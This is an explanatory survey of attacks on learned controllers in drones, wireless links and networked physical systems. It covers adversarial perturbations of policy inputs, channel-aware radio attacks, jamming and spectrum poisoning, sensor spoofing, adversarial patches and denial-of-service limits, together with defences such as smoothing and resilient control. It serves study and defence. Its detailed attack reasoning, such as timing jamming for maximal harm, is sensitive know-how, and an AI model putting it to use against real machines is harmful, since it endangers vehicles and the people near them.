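# Attacks on learned controllers in wireless, networked and physical systems, and the defences that carry over

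## What is a learned policy in a shared system, and where can an attacker reach it?

A learned policy is a trained model, usually a neural network, that maps what a system observes to what it does next. Engineers mostly produce one by reinforcement learning, in which the model tries out actions, usually in a simulator, and an algorithm adjusts its weights so that actions with good results become more likely. Researchers have trained such policies to fly drones, drive cars and pick radio channels. Each policy acts as a controller, which is anything that chooses the actions of a machine or network. An engineer would otherwise have designed the controller by hand.

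Many of these machines share a radio channel, a network, a road or airspace with strangers, who can interfere with them without touching their software. Whether the interference works depends on the attacker's goals, access, knowledge and resources, which security researchers describe in a threat model. Most research on attacking learned policies assumes that the attacker can edit the numbers fed into the neural network. An attacker with a transmitter or a printed poster is weaker in most ways but has a few advantages.

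### The control loop

A controller works in a loop. Sensors produce an observation, the policy turns it into an action, the machine responds physically, and the sensors measure the result.

A hypothetical drone carries a camera, a satellite-navigation receiver and an inertial sensor, which measures acceleration and rotation. It sends its measurements by radio to a computer on the ground, which runs the learned policy and sends back a command over the same link every 0.04 seconds. The link has 16 channels and changes channel after each command. If a command doesn't arrive, the drone keeps following the last one it received. At 5 metres per second, it travels 20 centimetres between commands, so if ten in a row are lost, it flies two metres further on an old command.

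In *Adaptive Outer-Loop Control of Quadrotors via Reinforcement Learning*, Saj, Vemuri and colleagues (2026) flew a real drone of this kind, a 31.5-gram quadrotor whose policy ran off-board, 50 times a second. The policy chose the total thrust and the desired rates of rotation. A conventional controller on board tracked those targets and ran much faster, as such inner loops generally do. *SoK* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2025), a review of 121 papers on sensor attacks, gives 400 cycles a second for the low-level controllers in PX4, an autopilot for drones. If the invented drone's inner loop runs at that rate, it acts 16 times between two commands from its policy.

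The policy receives late, noisy and incomplete measurements of the world, never its true state. For example, the camera does not show what is behind the drone, and nothing on board measures the wind directly. The usual mathematical model is the partially observable Markov decision process. *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes an environment with a true state s, which an action a moves to a new state s′ with probability T(s, a, s′). The agent gets only an observation o, whose probability depends on the action and the new state. To act well, it has to combine the newest observation with older ones into a running estimate of the state.

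Saj and colleagues dealt with this by giving their policy its last 32 observations at once, each with 22 numbers. At 50 observations a second, that is 0.64 seconds of history. The history compensates for delays and for what the sensors miss, but it also keeps a false reading in the policy's input for 0.64 seconds after the attacker has stopped.

### The radio link

Whether a radio message gets through depends mainly on the signal-to-interference-plus-noise ratio, or SINR: the power of the wanted signal at the receiver, divided by the power of the interference and background noise there. Zhong, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Harvest and Jam*, write it for a sensor that transmits at a constant power, which they set to 1:

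SINR = H / (G·p + σ²)

Here H is the channel gain of the wanted link, the fraction of the sensor's power that reaches the receiver. The jammer transmits at power p, a fraction G of that power reaches the same receiver, and σ² is the noise. H and G change from moment to moment as machines move and as walls block or reflect the signal, an effect called fading.

In a made-up example with H = 1 and σ² = 0.1, an undisturbed link has an SINR of 10. A jammer that adds 0.9 units of power at the receiver lowers it to 1. If a building then blocks nine tenths of the jammer's signal, the SINR rises to about 5, even though the jammer uses as much energy as before. With no jammer, the SINR also falls to 1 if the wanted signal fades to a tenth of its strength, so the receiver cannot distinguish an attack from ordinary fading by the SINR alone.

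A digital receiver checks each message for errors and discards damaged ones, so a packet either arrives whole or is lost. In the model of Zhong and colleagues, the chance of arrival never falls as SINR rises, and the exact curve depends on how the radio encodes its data. An attacker can therefore lower that chance by jamming, which means transmitting interference so that messages are lost. Jamming can deny service by blocking commands to the drone, but it cannot replace them with commands of the attacker's choice. Forging a command is a separate attack on the link's authentication.

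A reactive jammer interferes only once it detects a transmission, so it has to act before the packet ends. *Air Dominance in Sensor Networks* (2013) describes a protective system fast enough to do this, which read packets in flight and destroyed the malicious ones. Its reaction times were tens of microseconds, far shorter than the drone's command interval of 40,000 microseconds. The jammer also has to hear the signal. *A Survey on Wireless Security* (2015) points out that a jammer is useless when fading or an obstacle makes the legitimate signal too weak for it to detect. The survey also counts frequency hopping as a defence, provided the radio hops faster than the jammer reacts. A drone that hops once per command does not meet that condition, so if hopping protects it, the reason must be that the jammer has trouble finding the right channel.

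### Five points of attack

An attacker can reach the drone's control loop at five points: the input numbers in the ground computer's memory, the radio link, the sensors, the scene in front of the camera, and the behaviour of another participant, such as a second drone in the same airspace.

| Point of attack | What the attacker controls | What it must know | What it spends | How soon it can react |
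|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input array in memory | Every number the policy receives, within a small bound at each step | The policy's weights, or a similar policy trained for the same task | Almost no energy; the cost is access to the computer or its data path | Within the same step, if it can compute the change before the policy acts |
| Radio link | Interference power, and through it the chance that a message arrives | The frequencies, the timing and the channel in use; nothing about the weights | Transmit energy, up to a peak power and from a limited supply | Tens of microseconds after it detects a transmission |
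| Sensor | The signal that the sensor measures, which it can drown out or imitate | The type of sensor and where the machine is; to steer it, also how the machine combines its sensors | Energy and accurate aim, for as long as the effect must last | From one reading to the next, if it can follow the machine |
| Visible scene | The look and position of an object | Often the weights, and the angles from which the camera will pass | The making of the object and a visit to the site | Not at all once the object is in place, unless someone moves it |
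| Another participant | Its own movements or transmissions | How the policy responds to others, from observation or practice | Its own time, energy and freedom to do something else | One step of its own control loop |

An attacker who can write to the input array has usually broken into the ground computer already, and could in most cases overwrite the outgoing command instead. As an exception, *Safety in Embodied AI* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of over 500 papers, includes an attack that intercepts camera data before the operating system processes it, so the attacker can change the input but cannot directly overwrite the output. Still, a small change to the input is mainly interesting as a measure of how fragile the policy is.

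An attacker can disable sensors or make them produce false measurements. *Optimal Control of Sensor-Induced Illusions on Robotic Agents* (2025) notes that earlier work has shown most sensors on autonomous machines to be susceptible, including inertial sensors, lidar (which measures distance with laser light), radar and satellite navigation. On the drone, a false inertial reading goes straight into the fast onboard loop, which acts on it up to 16 times before the next command arrives, and making the learned policy more robust does not prevent this.

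A printed pattern cannot be adjusted once it is in place, so it has to work from every angle that matters. The drone study *Flying Adversarial Patches* (2023) handled this by optimising a single patch for several positions in the camera image, with full access to the neural network. The patch's great advantage is that it needs no connection to the victim while the attack runs. *Towards Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Environmental State Perturbation* (2025) points out more generally that a static change to the surroundings needs no real-time access to the agent, unlike most published attacks, which alter the agent's observations within a bound.

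The second drone, in the last row, does not have to transmit anything or break any rule. Researchers call its behaviour an adversarial policy when it has been trained to use ordinary actions to make another agent fail.

Wu and colleagues also list five targets, but theirs are the environment, observations, rewards, actions and policies. An attacker can use rewards only while the policy is training, and attacking the policy directly means tampering with the model itself. An outsider who encounters only the deployed machine can do neither.

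An attacker who reaches one of the five points may still do no harm. Zhang and colleagues stress that an error in one component matters only if it survives the later stages and changes how the vehicle moves. If the drone checks its satellite position against its camera and rejects the one that jumps, a successful attack on the satellite receiver achieves nothing. The success rate reported for an attack on a single component is therefore an upper bound on its success rate against the whole machine, and the real rate may be far lower.

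### What the attacker knows

The US standards agency NIST (2025) sorts attackers by knowledge. A white-box attacker knows everything about the model, including its training data, architecture, settings and any defences. A black-box attacker knows little or nothing about the model's internals and can at most submit inputs and see the outputs. Gray-box attackers fall in between and may, for example, know the architecture but not the weights. NIST concedes that white-box assumptions are very strong, but justifies them as a test against the worst case.

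Most published attacks assume white-box access, even when the attack is physical. Li and colleagues tabulate 29 adversarial attacks on camera-based perception, of which 20 assume white-box access, including 8 of the 14 physical ones. A sticker reported to fool a vision system may therefore have been designed with detailed knowledge of that system.

A radio jammer needs to know the channel and the physical system, not the model's weights. Zhong and colleagues assume an attacker that knows the equations governing each monitored process, the current gains of both radio paths, and the receiver's acknowledgements, which reveal which packets were lost. They justify this with Kerckhoffs's principle, which holds that security should not rest on secrecy. They add that a less informed jammer would face a partially observable problem of its own. Partial observation therefore hinders the attacker as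 well as the controller, and results about an all-knowing jammer overstate what a real one would manage.

### The digital baseline

The standard reference point for attacks on learned policies dates from 2017. Huang, Papernot and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies*, took policies that had finished training and made small changes to each image on its way in. They used the fast gradient sign method, which Ian Goodfellow, one of the paper's authors, had earlier developed with two other researchers for image classifiers:

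η = ε · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y))

The input x is the image, θ is the network's weights, and y is the policy's output, a set of preferences over the possible actions. J measures how far that output is from a firm choice of the action the policy currently prefers. The gradient ∇ₓJ gives the direction in which a small change to each input number would weaken that preference. The method uses only the gradient's sign and moves every number by exactly ε in that direction. The resulting change, η, is a digital perturbation, a small change written directly into the numbers, with a bound on each one at each step. Computing it takes a single gradient calculation, so an attacker might be able to finish it between two decisions.

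Tiny changes can do damage because there are so many of them. The policies received four images of 84 by 84 pixels, or 28,224 numbers between 0 and 1. With ε = 0.001, no pixel changes visibly, but the changes add up to about 28 in total size, and they all push the policy's output in the same direction.

Huang and colleagues tested three training algorithms (DQN, TRPO and A3C) on four Atari games (Chopper Command, Pong, Seaquest and Space Invaders). In many cases, ε = 0.001 cut the score by half or more, and DQN policies tended to be the most affected. They also tried concentrating the same total change on a few pixels. At ε = 0.001, that total is enough to turn about 28 pixels from black to white. For equal ε, this lowered scores more than any other variant. In Pong, the best change of this kind was to draw a fake ball below the real one.

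An ordinary 8-bit image stores brightness in steps of about 0.004, four times the size of that perturbation, and Huang and colleagues report that the attacked images were indistinguishable from the originals after conversion to 8 bits. Rounding would have erased the attack if the attacker had to go through an 8-bit image file. The fake ball would have survived the rounding, and it is also the only one of these attacks that looks like something a physical attacker could put in front of a camera.

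Keeping the weights secret only partly protected the victims. Huang and colleagues computed perturbations on one policy and applied them to another trained for the same task. The attack transferred best between policies trained with the same algorithm that differed only in their random starting weights. It transferred less well between policies trained with different algorithms, but in most games it still lowered scores significantly, especially at larger ε. The paper calls both cases black-box, although the attacker had the training environment in both. In the first case the attacker also knew the architecture, which NIST would call gray-box. Keeping the drone's policy secret therefore offers limited protection if outsiders can simulate its task.

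*Delving into Adversarial Attacks on Deep Policies* (Kos and Song, 2017) examined how precise and how quick such an attacker must be, using a policy that plays Pong. Random noise of up to 0.02 per pixel barely affected the policy, while crafted perturbations succeeded at far lower levels. An attacker who can add interference but cannot shape it number by number is therefore less of a threat. Attacking only every tenth frame achieved little, but recomputing the perturbation every tenth frame and reusing it in between worked as well as computing a fresh one each time. When the attacker struck only at moments when the policy's own estimate of future reward was high, about 120 changes per game did much more damage than 125 evenly spaced ones. An attacker who is slow or acts rarely can therefore still be effective, though choosing the moments this way requires access to the policy's internals.

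The 2017 scores also understate what a digital attacker can do. *Understanding Adversarial Attacks on Observations in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Qiaoben, Ying and colleagues, 2021) points out that the 2017 method pushes the policy away from its preferred action at every step, even though some of those actions may lead towards the worst outcome. In the paper's small grid-world example, the best and worst routes share a stretch, so an attacker who disrupts every move keeps the victim from reaching the worst outcome. Attacks that first identify a bad outcome and then steer the policy towards it lowered scores further in most of the games and simulated robots tested.

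All of this happened in simulators, where the attacker could rewrite the whole input at every step and had unlimited resources. The drone's attacker is limited by battery, position, reaction time and an incomplete view of the target. Defenders also have reason for caution, since NIST observes that the field has a history of publishing defences that look good against weak attackers and then fail against stronger ones. It remains to ask which attacks physical limits prevent, which they still allow, and which defences still work when the controller they protect is learned.

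## How does a limit on transmit power differ from a limit on input changes?

A digital bound limits how much an attacker can change the model's input. A power budget limits only the signal leaving the attacker's antenna, which the radio channel can weaken a thousandfold or more before it reaches the receiver. But an attacker who moves close enough to the receiver can exceed any digital bound with the same transmitter.

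Researchers have worked out the difference mostly on modulation classifiers. Modulation is the way a radio encodes bits in the amplitude, phase or frequency of a wave, and these neural networks recognise the type from a short stretch of signal. They don't choose actions, so the results need some adapting before they apply to a learned policy.

### The bound at the receiver

Sadeghi and Larsson (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks on Deep-Learning Based Radio Signal Classification*, added perturbations directly to a classifier's input. The input was 256 numbers, two for each of 128 samples of the wave, and the network classified it as one of 11 modulation types. They limited the perturbation's total energy instead of limiting each number separately, because a transmitter has to supply that energy. They measured the perturbation's power relative to the noise (the perturbation-to-noise ratio, PNR)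 and to the wanted signal (the perturbation-to-signal ratio, PSR). Both ratios are in decibels, where 0 dB means equal power, −10 dB a tenth and −20 dB a hundredth.

When the attacker knew the exact input, a perturbation as strong as the noise made the classifier wrong every time. Sadeghi and Larsson also built a universal perturbation, a single pattern that works on most inputs. It halved the accuracy at a perturbation-to-signal ratio of −10 dB, which is a tenth of the signal's power. Random noise of the same power reduced accuracy much less. An attacker who can shape what the classifier receives therefore needs far less power than an ordinary jammer.

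In this test, however, the pattern reached the classifier exactly as designed. *Evaluating Adversarial Evasion Attacks in the Context of Wireless Communications* (Flowers, Buehrer and Headley, 2019) points out that Sadeghi and Larsson applied no channel model to the pattern, and notes that receiver effects can also make an attack less successful.

### The budget at the antenna

Kim, Sagduyu and colleagues (2020), in *Channel-Aware Adversarial Attacks Against Deep Learning-Based Wireless Signal Classifiers*, moved the limit to the attacker's antenna. In their model, the receiver gets

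r = H_tr x + H_ar δ + n, with ‖δ‖² ≤ P_max

Here x is the transmitter's signal, a list of 128 complex numbers, one per sample. The size of each number gives the wave's amplitude and its angle gives the phase. The attacker's signal δ has the same length, and n is random noise. H_tr describes the channel from the transmitter to the receiver, and H_ar the channel from the attacker to the receiver. Both are diagonal matrices, which means the channel multiplies each sample by a complex number h of its own. The size of h scales the amplitude and its angle rotates the phase. The squared size of h is the fraction of power that arrives, which H and G stood for in the earlier SINR formula.

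The term ‖δ‖² adds up the squared amplitudes of all 128 samples. P_max therefore limits the energy used on one input, although the paper calls it a power budget.

If every h on the attacker's path equals 1, the model reduces to Sadeghi and Larsson's direct-input attack, which Kim and colleagues call the best case for the attacker. If the channel instead multiplies all samples by the same h, the budget at the antenna becomes a bound on the received input:

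size of the received perturbation ≤ |h| · √P_max

This bound depends on where the attacker is. In free space, the power spreads over a sphere whose area grows with the square of the distance, so doubling the distance quarters the received power and halves the amplitude. For example, say an attack needs a received perturbation of size 1, and the attacker's transmitter at full power delivers exactly that from 10 metres away. From 100 metres, it delivers 0.1, and the attacker would need 100 times the power to succeed. From 1 metre, it delivers 10, which is outside the guarantee of a defence proven only for perturbations up to size 1.

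Signals fade faster in a city. Kim and colleagues placed the simulated attacker at ten times a reference distance and multiplied the signal's amplitude by (1/10)^2.7, or about 0.002, before adding random losses from obstacles and reflections. Applying the exponent to amplitude in this way leaves about four millionths of the power. Engineers more often apply such an exponent to the power itself, which would leave about 0.2%. Either way, a perturbation just strong enough to work when added directly to the input would arrive far too weak.

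More power would compensate for distance, but it doesn't correct the phase. The attack pushes each sample in the direction that most increases the classifier's error. If the channel rotates this push by an angle θ, only a fraction cos θ of it still points that way, which is half at 60 degrees and none at 90. At 180 degrees the push makes the classifier more likely to be right. When the rotation varies randomly from sample to sample, the pushes cancel out on average. The attacker can still raise the power until the signal becomes unreadable, but noise would do the same without the careful design.

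A perturbation computed for particular samples also has to arrive at the same time as those samples. Kim and colleagues assume perfect synchronisation. Timing may matter less than expected for universal perturbations, since Sadeghi and Larsson shifted theirs by random numbers of samples and found it nearly as destructive. Their test did not include a channel, so it shows only that timing alone is not much of an obstacle.

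### Attacks that account for the channel

Kim and colleagues ran their simulations on the same classifier and dataset as Sadeghi and Larsson, mostly with a signal ten times as strong as the noise. At low PNR, an attack that ignored the channel barely changed the classifier's accuracy. Attacks that corrected for the channel lowered it considerably, but how much depended heavily on the method of correction.

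To correct for the channel, the attacker can divide each sample of the desired perturbation by h so that it arrives in the right shape, but most of the energy then goes into the samples that the channel carries worst. Multiplying by the complex conjugate of h also cancels the rotation, and it puts the energy where the channel is strong. For example, take two samples with gains of 1 and 0.1 and an energy budget of 101. By dividing, the attacker transmits amplitudes of 1 and 10 and delivers 1 and 1. By multiplying, it transmits 10 and 1 and delivers 10 and 0.1. If the classifier is equally sensitive to both samples, multiplying has about five times the effect of dividing.

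Multiplying also worked better than dividing in the simulations. At most power levels, the strongest attack also multiplied, but accepted any wrong answer. An attacker who insists on a particular wrong answer has only ten to choose from, and so can push in only ten directions.

An outsider rarely knows h exactly, so Kim and colleagues also tested an attacker who knows only how the channel varies statistically. This attacker simulates many possible channels, computes a perturbation for each, and transmits the pattern the perturbations have most in common. Another attacker knew the channel exactly but not the message, and built a universal perturbation from 40 recorded signals. The second attacker did better, so knowing the channel helped more than knowing the message.

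Kim and colleagues then tested an attacker who did not know the classifier either. Results changed little when the attacker designed the attack on a substitute network with the same architecture. When the substitute had one extra hidden layer, the attack did about as well at high PNR as one that ignored the channel. Sadeghi and Larsson had seen almost no loss when they transferred a perturbation from a quite different network, but their setup did not include a channel. It seems that an attacker can succeed when either the model or the channel is unknown, but much less easily when both are.

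Each receiver in range gets the attacker's transmission through a different channel. In a simulation with two receivers, a perturbation designed for one had no effect on the other. To fool both, the attacker needed one signal that worked reasonably well through both channels. Designing that signal for both receivers at once worked better than computing a perturbation for each and adding the two. When one receiver had a stronger channel, the best joint design gave that receiver half as much weight as the other.

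### Experiments with real radios

In 2020 it was still unclear whether such attacks would work outside simulations. Restuccia and Melodia (2020), in *Deep Learning at the Physical Layer*, thought that the changing channel might defeat them. Channels also disturb the classifiers themselves. In an experiment they describe, a network had to tell 20 near-identical radios apart, and the channel alone lowered its accuracy from 85% to 9%.

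The best measurements so far are in *Zero-Knowledge Remote Adversarial Attack against Wi-Fi-based Human Activity Recognition for Privacy Protection* (Kim, Panchagatti and colleagues, 2026), which is by a different Kim and a different group. The paper describes an attack on a device that uses Wi-Fi signals to infer what people in a room are doing. Every Wi-Fi packet begins with a preamble that the receiver already knows and uses to estimate the channel. People's movements change the channel, so a neural network can recognise activities from a series of estimates. The attacker is the router, which perturbs its own preambles to protect people's privacy. It uses a small learned policy to compute each perturbation from the last five channel estimates.

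In live tests between software-defined radios (radios that process their signals in software), the attack more than halved the classifier's accuracy at a PSR of −4 dB, while 99.7% of packets still arrived. At −2 dB the classifier did no better than guessing. Kim, Panchagatti and colleagues define PSR as a ratio of amplitudes, so by the usual convention a perturbation at −4 dB has 63% of the preamble's amplitude. On recorded data, the attack needed at most 1.9 dB more to achieve the same result as perturbations written directly into the classifier's input, so having to work over the air made the attack only slightly harder.

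The router, however, has two advantages over an attacker with a separate antenna. Its perturbation travels with its own signal over the same channel, so timing is not a problem. The channel is also the same in both directions, so the router can measure it from the packets it receives, and each measurement stays usable for about 20 milliseconds.

Other recent hardware experiments concern radio fingerprinting, which identifies a transmitter by small imperfections in its circuits. *Adversarial Attacks Against Deep Learning-Based Radio Frequency Fingerprint Identification* (2025) used ten commercial low-power LoRa transmitters and examined attacks that run in real time or rely on a substitute model or device. In *An Adversarial-Driven Experimental Study on Deep Learning for RF Fingerprinting* (2025), the attacker was about two metres from the receiver, so the signal lost little power. *SATversary*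 (2025), on satellite fingerprinting, sent signals through a cable or a channel emulator and gave both radios a common clock, which kept them synchronised. A real attacker would have to overcome distance and timing problems that these laboratory set-ups reduce. All four experiments target classifiers, so none measures what happens when a policy acts on the disturbed signal.

### Smoothing and rejection as defences

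Kim, Sagduyu and colleagues propose defending the classifier with randomized smoothing, which exposes it to random noise so that small changes to its input affect it less. During training, they added several noisy copies of each signal. With weak noise, of standard deviation 0.001 or 0.005, the classifier did better than the original at every attack strength tested. The copies probably helped partly because the network had more parameters than training samples. Stronger noise lowered accuracy, and more copies made the classifier more robust but slower to train.

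At test time, the classifier labels 20 noisy copies of the received signal and takes a vote. In one example, an attacker had disguised a QAM64 signal as QAM16. Fourteen copies were labelled QAM64 and six QAM16. The majority was right, but the classifier abstained because 95% confidence required at least 15 votes. In another example, all 20 votes were correct. Smoothing can provide a guarantee against every perturbation up to a certain size, but neither example gives such a size, and the 95% confidence only concerns which label wins the vote. Any such guarantee would only limit changes to the signal as received, and the defender doesn't control how close the attacker gets.

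Other defences also let the classifier reject an input instead of classifying it. *Countermeasures Against Adversarial Examples in Radio Signal Classification* (2024) combined rejection with added noise and softened training labels, and the defended classifier was more accurate under attack than an undefended network. *A Neural Rejection System Against Universal Adversarial Perturbations in Radio Signal Classification* (Zhang, Lambotharan and colleagues, 2025) reported a significant gain against universal perturbations, even when the attacker knew the model.

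Abstaining is less useful to a controller. If the policy abstains, the drone from the previous section keeps following its last command, so an attacker who makes the policy abstain often enough gets the same result as a jammer.

### From a classifier to a policy

The channel model also applies to any policy that reads radio measurements directly, such as one that chooses a frequency based on the power received on each. The channel weakens the attacker's signal and shifts its phase before it reaches the policy.

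The drone's policy is different because its measurements travel as packets, which arrive whole or not at all. A perturbation on the radio link therefore can't shift one pixel by 0.001. Even a carefully designed one can only block packets, which amounts to jamming. Similarly, in the Wi-Fi experiment, at the perturbation levels that Kim, Panchagatti and colleagues examined for errors, most packets had none, but many of the damaged ones had nearly half of their 8,000 bits wrong.

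Classification accuracy is also a poor predictor of how well a policy will do. A policy may recover from one bad reading at the next step, or a series of small errors may push it steadily off course. In the 2020 simulations, P_max applied to each signal separately, so the attacker never had to decide which signals were worth attacking. A battery-powered jammer has to make that choice because its total energy is limited.

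### Peak, average and total energy

Suppose an attacker can transmit at up to 10 watts and the drone receives a command every 0.04 seconds. Transmitting at full power for one interval takes 0.4 joules. The table shows how many intervals the attacker can cover under different additional limits.

| Limit on the attacker | Flight of 40 seconds (1,000 intervals) | Flight of 400 seconds (10,000 intervals) |
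|---|---|---|
| Peak of 10 watts only | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Peak of 10 watts, average of 1 watt over the flight | 100 | 1,000 |
| Peak of 10 watts, total of 40 joules | 100 | 100 |

A digital bound on input changes works like a limit on peak power because it applies separately at each step. The attacker may change the input 10,000 times, but never by more than ε, and it can't carry any unused allowance over to a later step. An attacker with a fixed amount of energy, however, can save it for the moments when it does the most harm. Such timing made a large difference in the Pong experiments of 2017.

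The effect of an average limit depends on how the average is calculated. If it covers the whole flight, the attacker in the table can use all of its 100 intervals in the first four seconds. If the average since take-off must stay below 1 watt at every moment, the attacker has to wait 0.4 seconds for each interval at full power.

The privacy router scales each perturbation to keep the running average of its power, relative to the preamble, at a chosen level. Over a whole activity, it came within 5% of that level on average. Attackers who have the entire recording in advance instead concentrate power on a few critical moments. These peaks damage communication more and may achieve nothing if the classifier uses a different part of the signal, so concentrating power helps only if the attacker knows which moments matter.

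### Perturbations that change slowly

The usual digital bound also lets the attacker reverse direction completely from one step to the next. Many physical disturbances can't do that. Liang, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Game-Theoretic Robust RL Handles Temporally-Coupled Perturbations*, give the example of wind, which rarely blows hard from the south-east at one moment and from the north-west at the next. They add a second limit to the usual one:

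‖p_t‖ ≤ ε and ‖p_(t+1) − p_t‖ ≤ ε̄

Here p_t is the perturbation at step t, ε limits its size, and ε̄ limits how much it changes between steps. Liang and colleagues mostly set ε̄ to a fifth of ε, so the attacker needs ten steps to go from the largest perturbation in one direction to the largest in the opposite direction. Once ε̄ reaches 2ε, the limit on change has no effect.

In tests on simulated walking robots, coupled perturbations could do more damage than ordinary ones to policies trained to resist the ordinary kind, even though the coupled attacker is more restricted. One such policy kept its balance under ordinary attacks but tended to fall to one side under a steady push. It did better again when Liang and colleagues loosened the limit on change.

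Loosening a limit takes no options away from an attacker, so the best possible attack cannot get weaker. The attackers without the second limit must have missed their best attack. Liang and colleagues trained their attackers by reinforcement learning, and the second limit probably helped by leaving fewer possibilities to search. The policies were therefore less robust than their scores under ordinary attacks suggested.

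The defence in the same paper, GRAD, trains a growing collection of agents and attackers against each other. Under coupled perturbations of the observations, it scored on average 45% higher than the strongest alternative. Without an attack, it performed about as well as the others. The paper also proves that GRAD converges to an approximate equilibrium, in which neither side could gain much by changing its strategy. But the proof assumes a fixed number of discrete actions, and the simulated robots have continuous ones, so only the experiments support using GRAD on these robots.

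Coupling limits how quickly an attack can change, which is more realistic for some physical attacks than others. It suits attacks that act through a vehicle's position or the force of the wind, because these change gradually. But a transmitter can switch on and off within a single step of the control loop, so coupling would rule out attacks that a real jammer could carry out.

### Interference that needs no model

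All these small-perturbation models exclude the simplest attack, which is to jam the signal with noise. A jammer doesn't need to know the policy's weights, or the phase of its own channel to the receiver, because rotating the phase of noise doesn't make it less disruptive. It needs more power than a crafted perturbation, as Sadeghi and Larsson's comparison showed, and distance weakens its signal. But it can disrupt every receiver that its signal reaches with enough power, without having to compromise between their channels.

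A jammer can also mislead a learned system without designing a perturbation for its neural network. In *Adversarial Deep Learning for Over-the-Air Spectrum Poisoning Attacks*, Sagduyu, Erpek and Shi (2019) studied a radio that listens briefly for a free channel before it transmits. The attacker transmits while the radio is listening, which falsifies the radio's measurements. If the radio concludes that the channel is busy, it stays silent, and the attacker doesn't need to use energy jamming a whole message. As a defence, they had the radio mislead the attacker, which helped the radio sustain its throughput.

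*Malicious Attacks and Defenses for Deep-Reinforcement-Learning-Based Dynamic Spectrum Access* (2025) tested crafted perturbations and jamming on the same kind of learned policy, one that looks for free channels in a shared band. Only the perturbing attacker knew the model. In simulation, both attacks disrupted the policy's use of the spectrum and made communication worse, so knowing the model was not necessary to do harm. The proposed defences made the system more robust. Which attack needs less power depends on how well the perturbing attacker knows its channel and how much interference the policy can tolerate.

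## How much jamming does it take to make a controlled machine fail?

A jammer on the command link can force a machine to act on old information, but can't steer it. Some machines can run on old information for a long time, while others fall over within a second.

Most models assume that when a command goes missing, the actuator (the motor or valve that carries out commands) either holds the last command it received or applies zero. Cetinkaya, Ishii and Hayakawa (2019), in *An Overview on Denial-of-Service Attacks in Control Systems*, call zero input one of the most common choices in research on unreliable networks. The drone from the first section holds its last command.

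A held command suits only the moment for which the controller computed it. For example, a motor balancing a rod on its end pushes the rod left when it leans right. If the jammer blocks every later command, the motor keeps pushing after the rod has passed upright and throws it over to the left.

Even without a wrong push, the rod would soon fall. Gravity pulls a tilted rod further over, and the pull grows with the tilt, so a small error grows exponentially:

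error after t seconds = initial error · e^(a·t)

If a is 4 per second, an error of 0.1 degrees grows to 0.7 degrees in half a second and to 5.5 degrees in a second. Engineers call a machine unstable if its errors grow like this. A stable machine, such as a pendulum that hangs down, returns to rest without commands.

The drone is an intermediate case because its onboard loop keeps working when the radio link fails. If the last command told it to rotate at 10 degrees per second, ten lost commands add 4 degrees of tilt. That is a problem near a wall, but the tilt grows much more slowly than it would exponentially. A drone whose motors take orders directly from the ground would fail sooner.

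### Measuring how close a machine is to failing

Tilt alone doesn't show how much danger the rod is in, since an upright rod that rotates fast is also about to fall. Control engineers therefore combine all the state variables into one number, called a Lyapunov function. It is zero when the machine is perfectly balanced and positive otherwise, and it decreases for as long as the controller works properly. The usual choice is

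V(x) = xᵀPx

where x is the list of state variables, measured from the balanced state, and P is a matrix of weights. For the rod, a simple version might be V = (tilt)² + (rotation speed)²/16. A rod at rest with a tilt of 3 degrees and an upright rod that rotates at 12 degrees per second then both have V = 9.

The machine fails when it leaves a safe region, for example by tilting more than 12 degrees. V_crit is the smallest value of V on the edge of that region. As long as V stays below V_crit, the machine can't have reached the edge.

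### Limits on how long and how often

De Persis and Tesi (2013), in *Resilient Control under Denial-of-Service*, asked how much jamming a linear system can take if nobody knows the attacker's strategy. They avoided treating losses as random, because an intelligent attacker need not follow any probability distribution. In one version of their proof, V falls at a rate of at least ω₁ while the link works and grows at a rate of at most ω₂ while the attacker blocks it. If the attacker has jammed for D of the first t seconds, then

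V(t) ≤ V(0) · e^(−ω₁(t − D) + ω₂D)

The machine returns to balance if the long-run share of time spent jammed stays below ω₁/(ω₁ + ω₂). With ω₁ = 1 and ω₂ = 4, for example, the limit is 20%, because two seconds of jamming in every ten would increase V exactly as much as the other eight seconds reduce it.

De Persis and Tesi write the limit on the attacker as D ≤ κ + t/τ, where 1/τ is the long-run share and κ is an extra allowance in seconds. The allowance matters a lot for a machine that can crash. With κ = 1 and the same rates, the attacker may jam for the whole first second, and V may grow by a factor of e⁴, or about 55. By the theorem, V still eventually returns to zero, but the rod may have fallen before then.

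This limit also counts jamming from the start, so at an allowed share of 15%, an attacker who stays silent for 300 seconds could then jam continuously for 45 seconds. The theorem still holds because its model has no wind or sensor noise. After 300 quiet seconds, the modelled machine is so close to perfect balance that its deviation can grow for 45 seconds without mattering. Wind and sensor noise keep a real machine from ever getting that close.

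Researchers now usually cite De Persis and Tesi's 2015 paper for limits on both the duration and the frequency of attacks. *Characterization of full-scale denial-of-service* (2023), for example, adopts both of their limits. Gao, Jiang and Chai (2024), in *Resilient control under denial-of-service and uncertainty*, apply them to every interval from t_a to t_b, which stops the attacker from saving up indefinitely:

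number of attacks ≤ η + (t_b − t_a)/τ_D

total time under attack ≤ κ + (t_b − t_a)/T

Here τ_D is roughly the average time between the starts of attacks, and 1/T is the share of time under attack. The constants η and κ allow for short-term bursts. *Finite-Time Stability Under Denial of Service* (2020) justifies such limits by pointing to countermeasures that restrict how long and how often an attacker can block the link.

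The frequency of jamming matters because a controller may not detect that a burst has ended until its next retry. De Persis and Tesi show that each burst can therefore add up to one retry interval to the time the machine goes without new commands. If the controller retries every 0.04 seconds and the attacker can jam for 0.4 seconds in total, a single burst leaves the machine without new commands for up to 0.44 seconds. Ten separate bursts of 0.04 seconds can do so for up to 0.8 seconds in total.

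Their controllers therefore change their timing under attack. While the link works, they can save bandwidth by sending only when the last transmitted state has become too inaccurate. If no acknowledgement arrives, they retry at a faster fixed rate. De Persis and Tesi also prove that a designer can make the machine tolerate any jammed share below 100% by correcting errors more aggressively, but this causes larger overshoots and requires more frequent updates.

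### One long burst or many short ones

Another classical result seems to support the opposite strategy. Zhang, Cheng, Shi and Chen (2015) studied an attacker who can block a fixed number of messages from a sensor, and found that blocking them consecutively causes the largest error in the receiver's estimate of the system's state.

Suppose this error is 1 after each message that arrives and doubles with each one lost. Four losses in a row give errors of 2, 4, 8 and 16, which total 30. The errors total 12 for two separate pairs of losses and 8 for four isolated losses.

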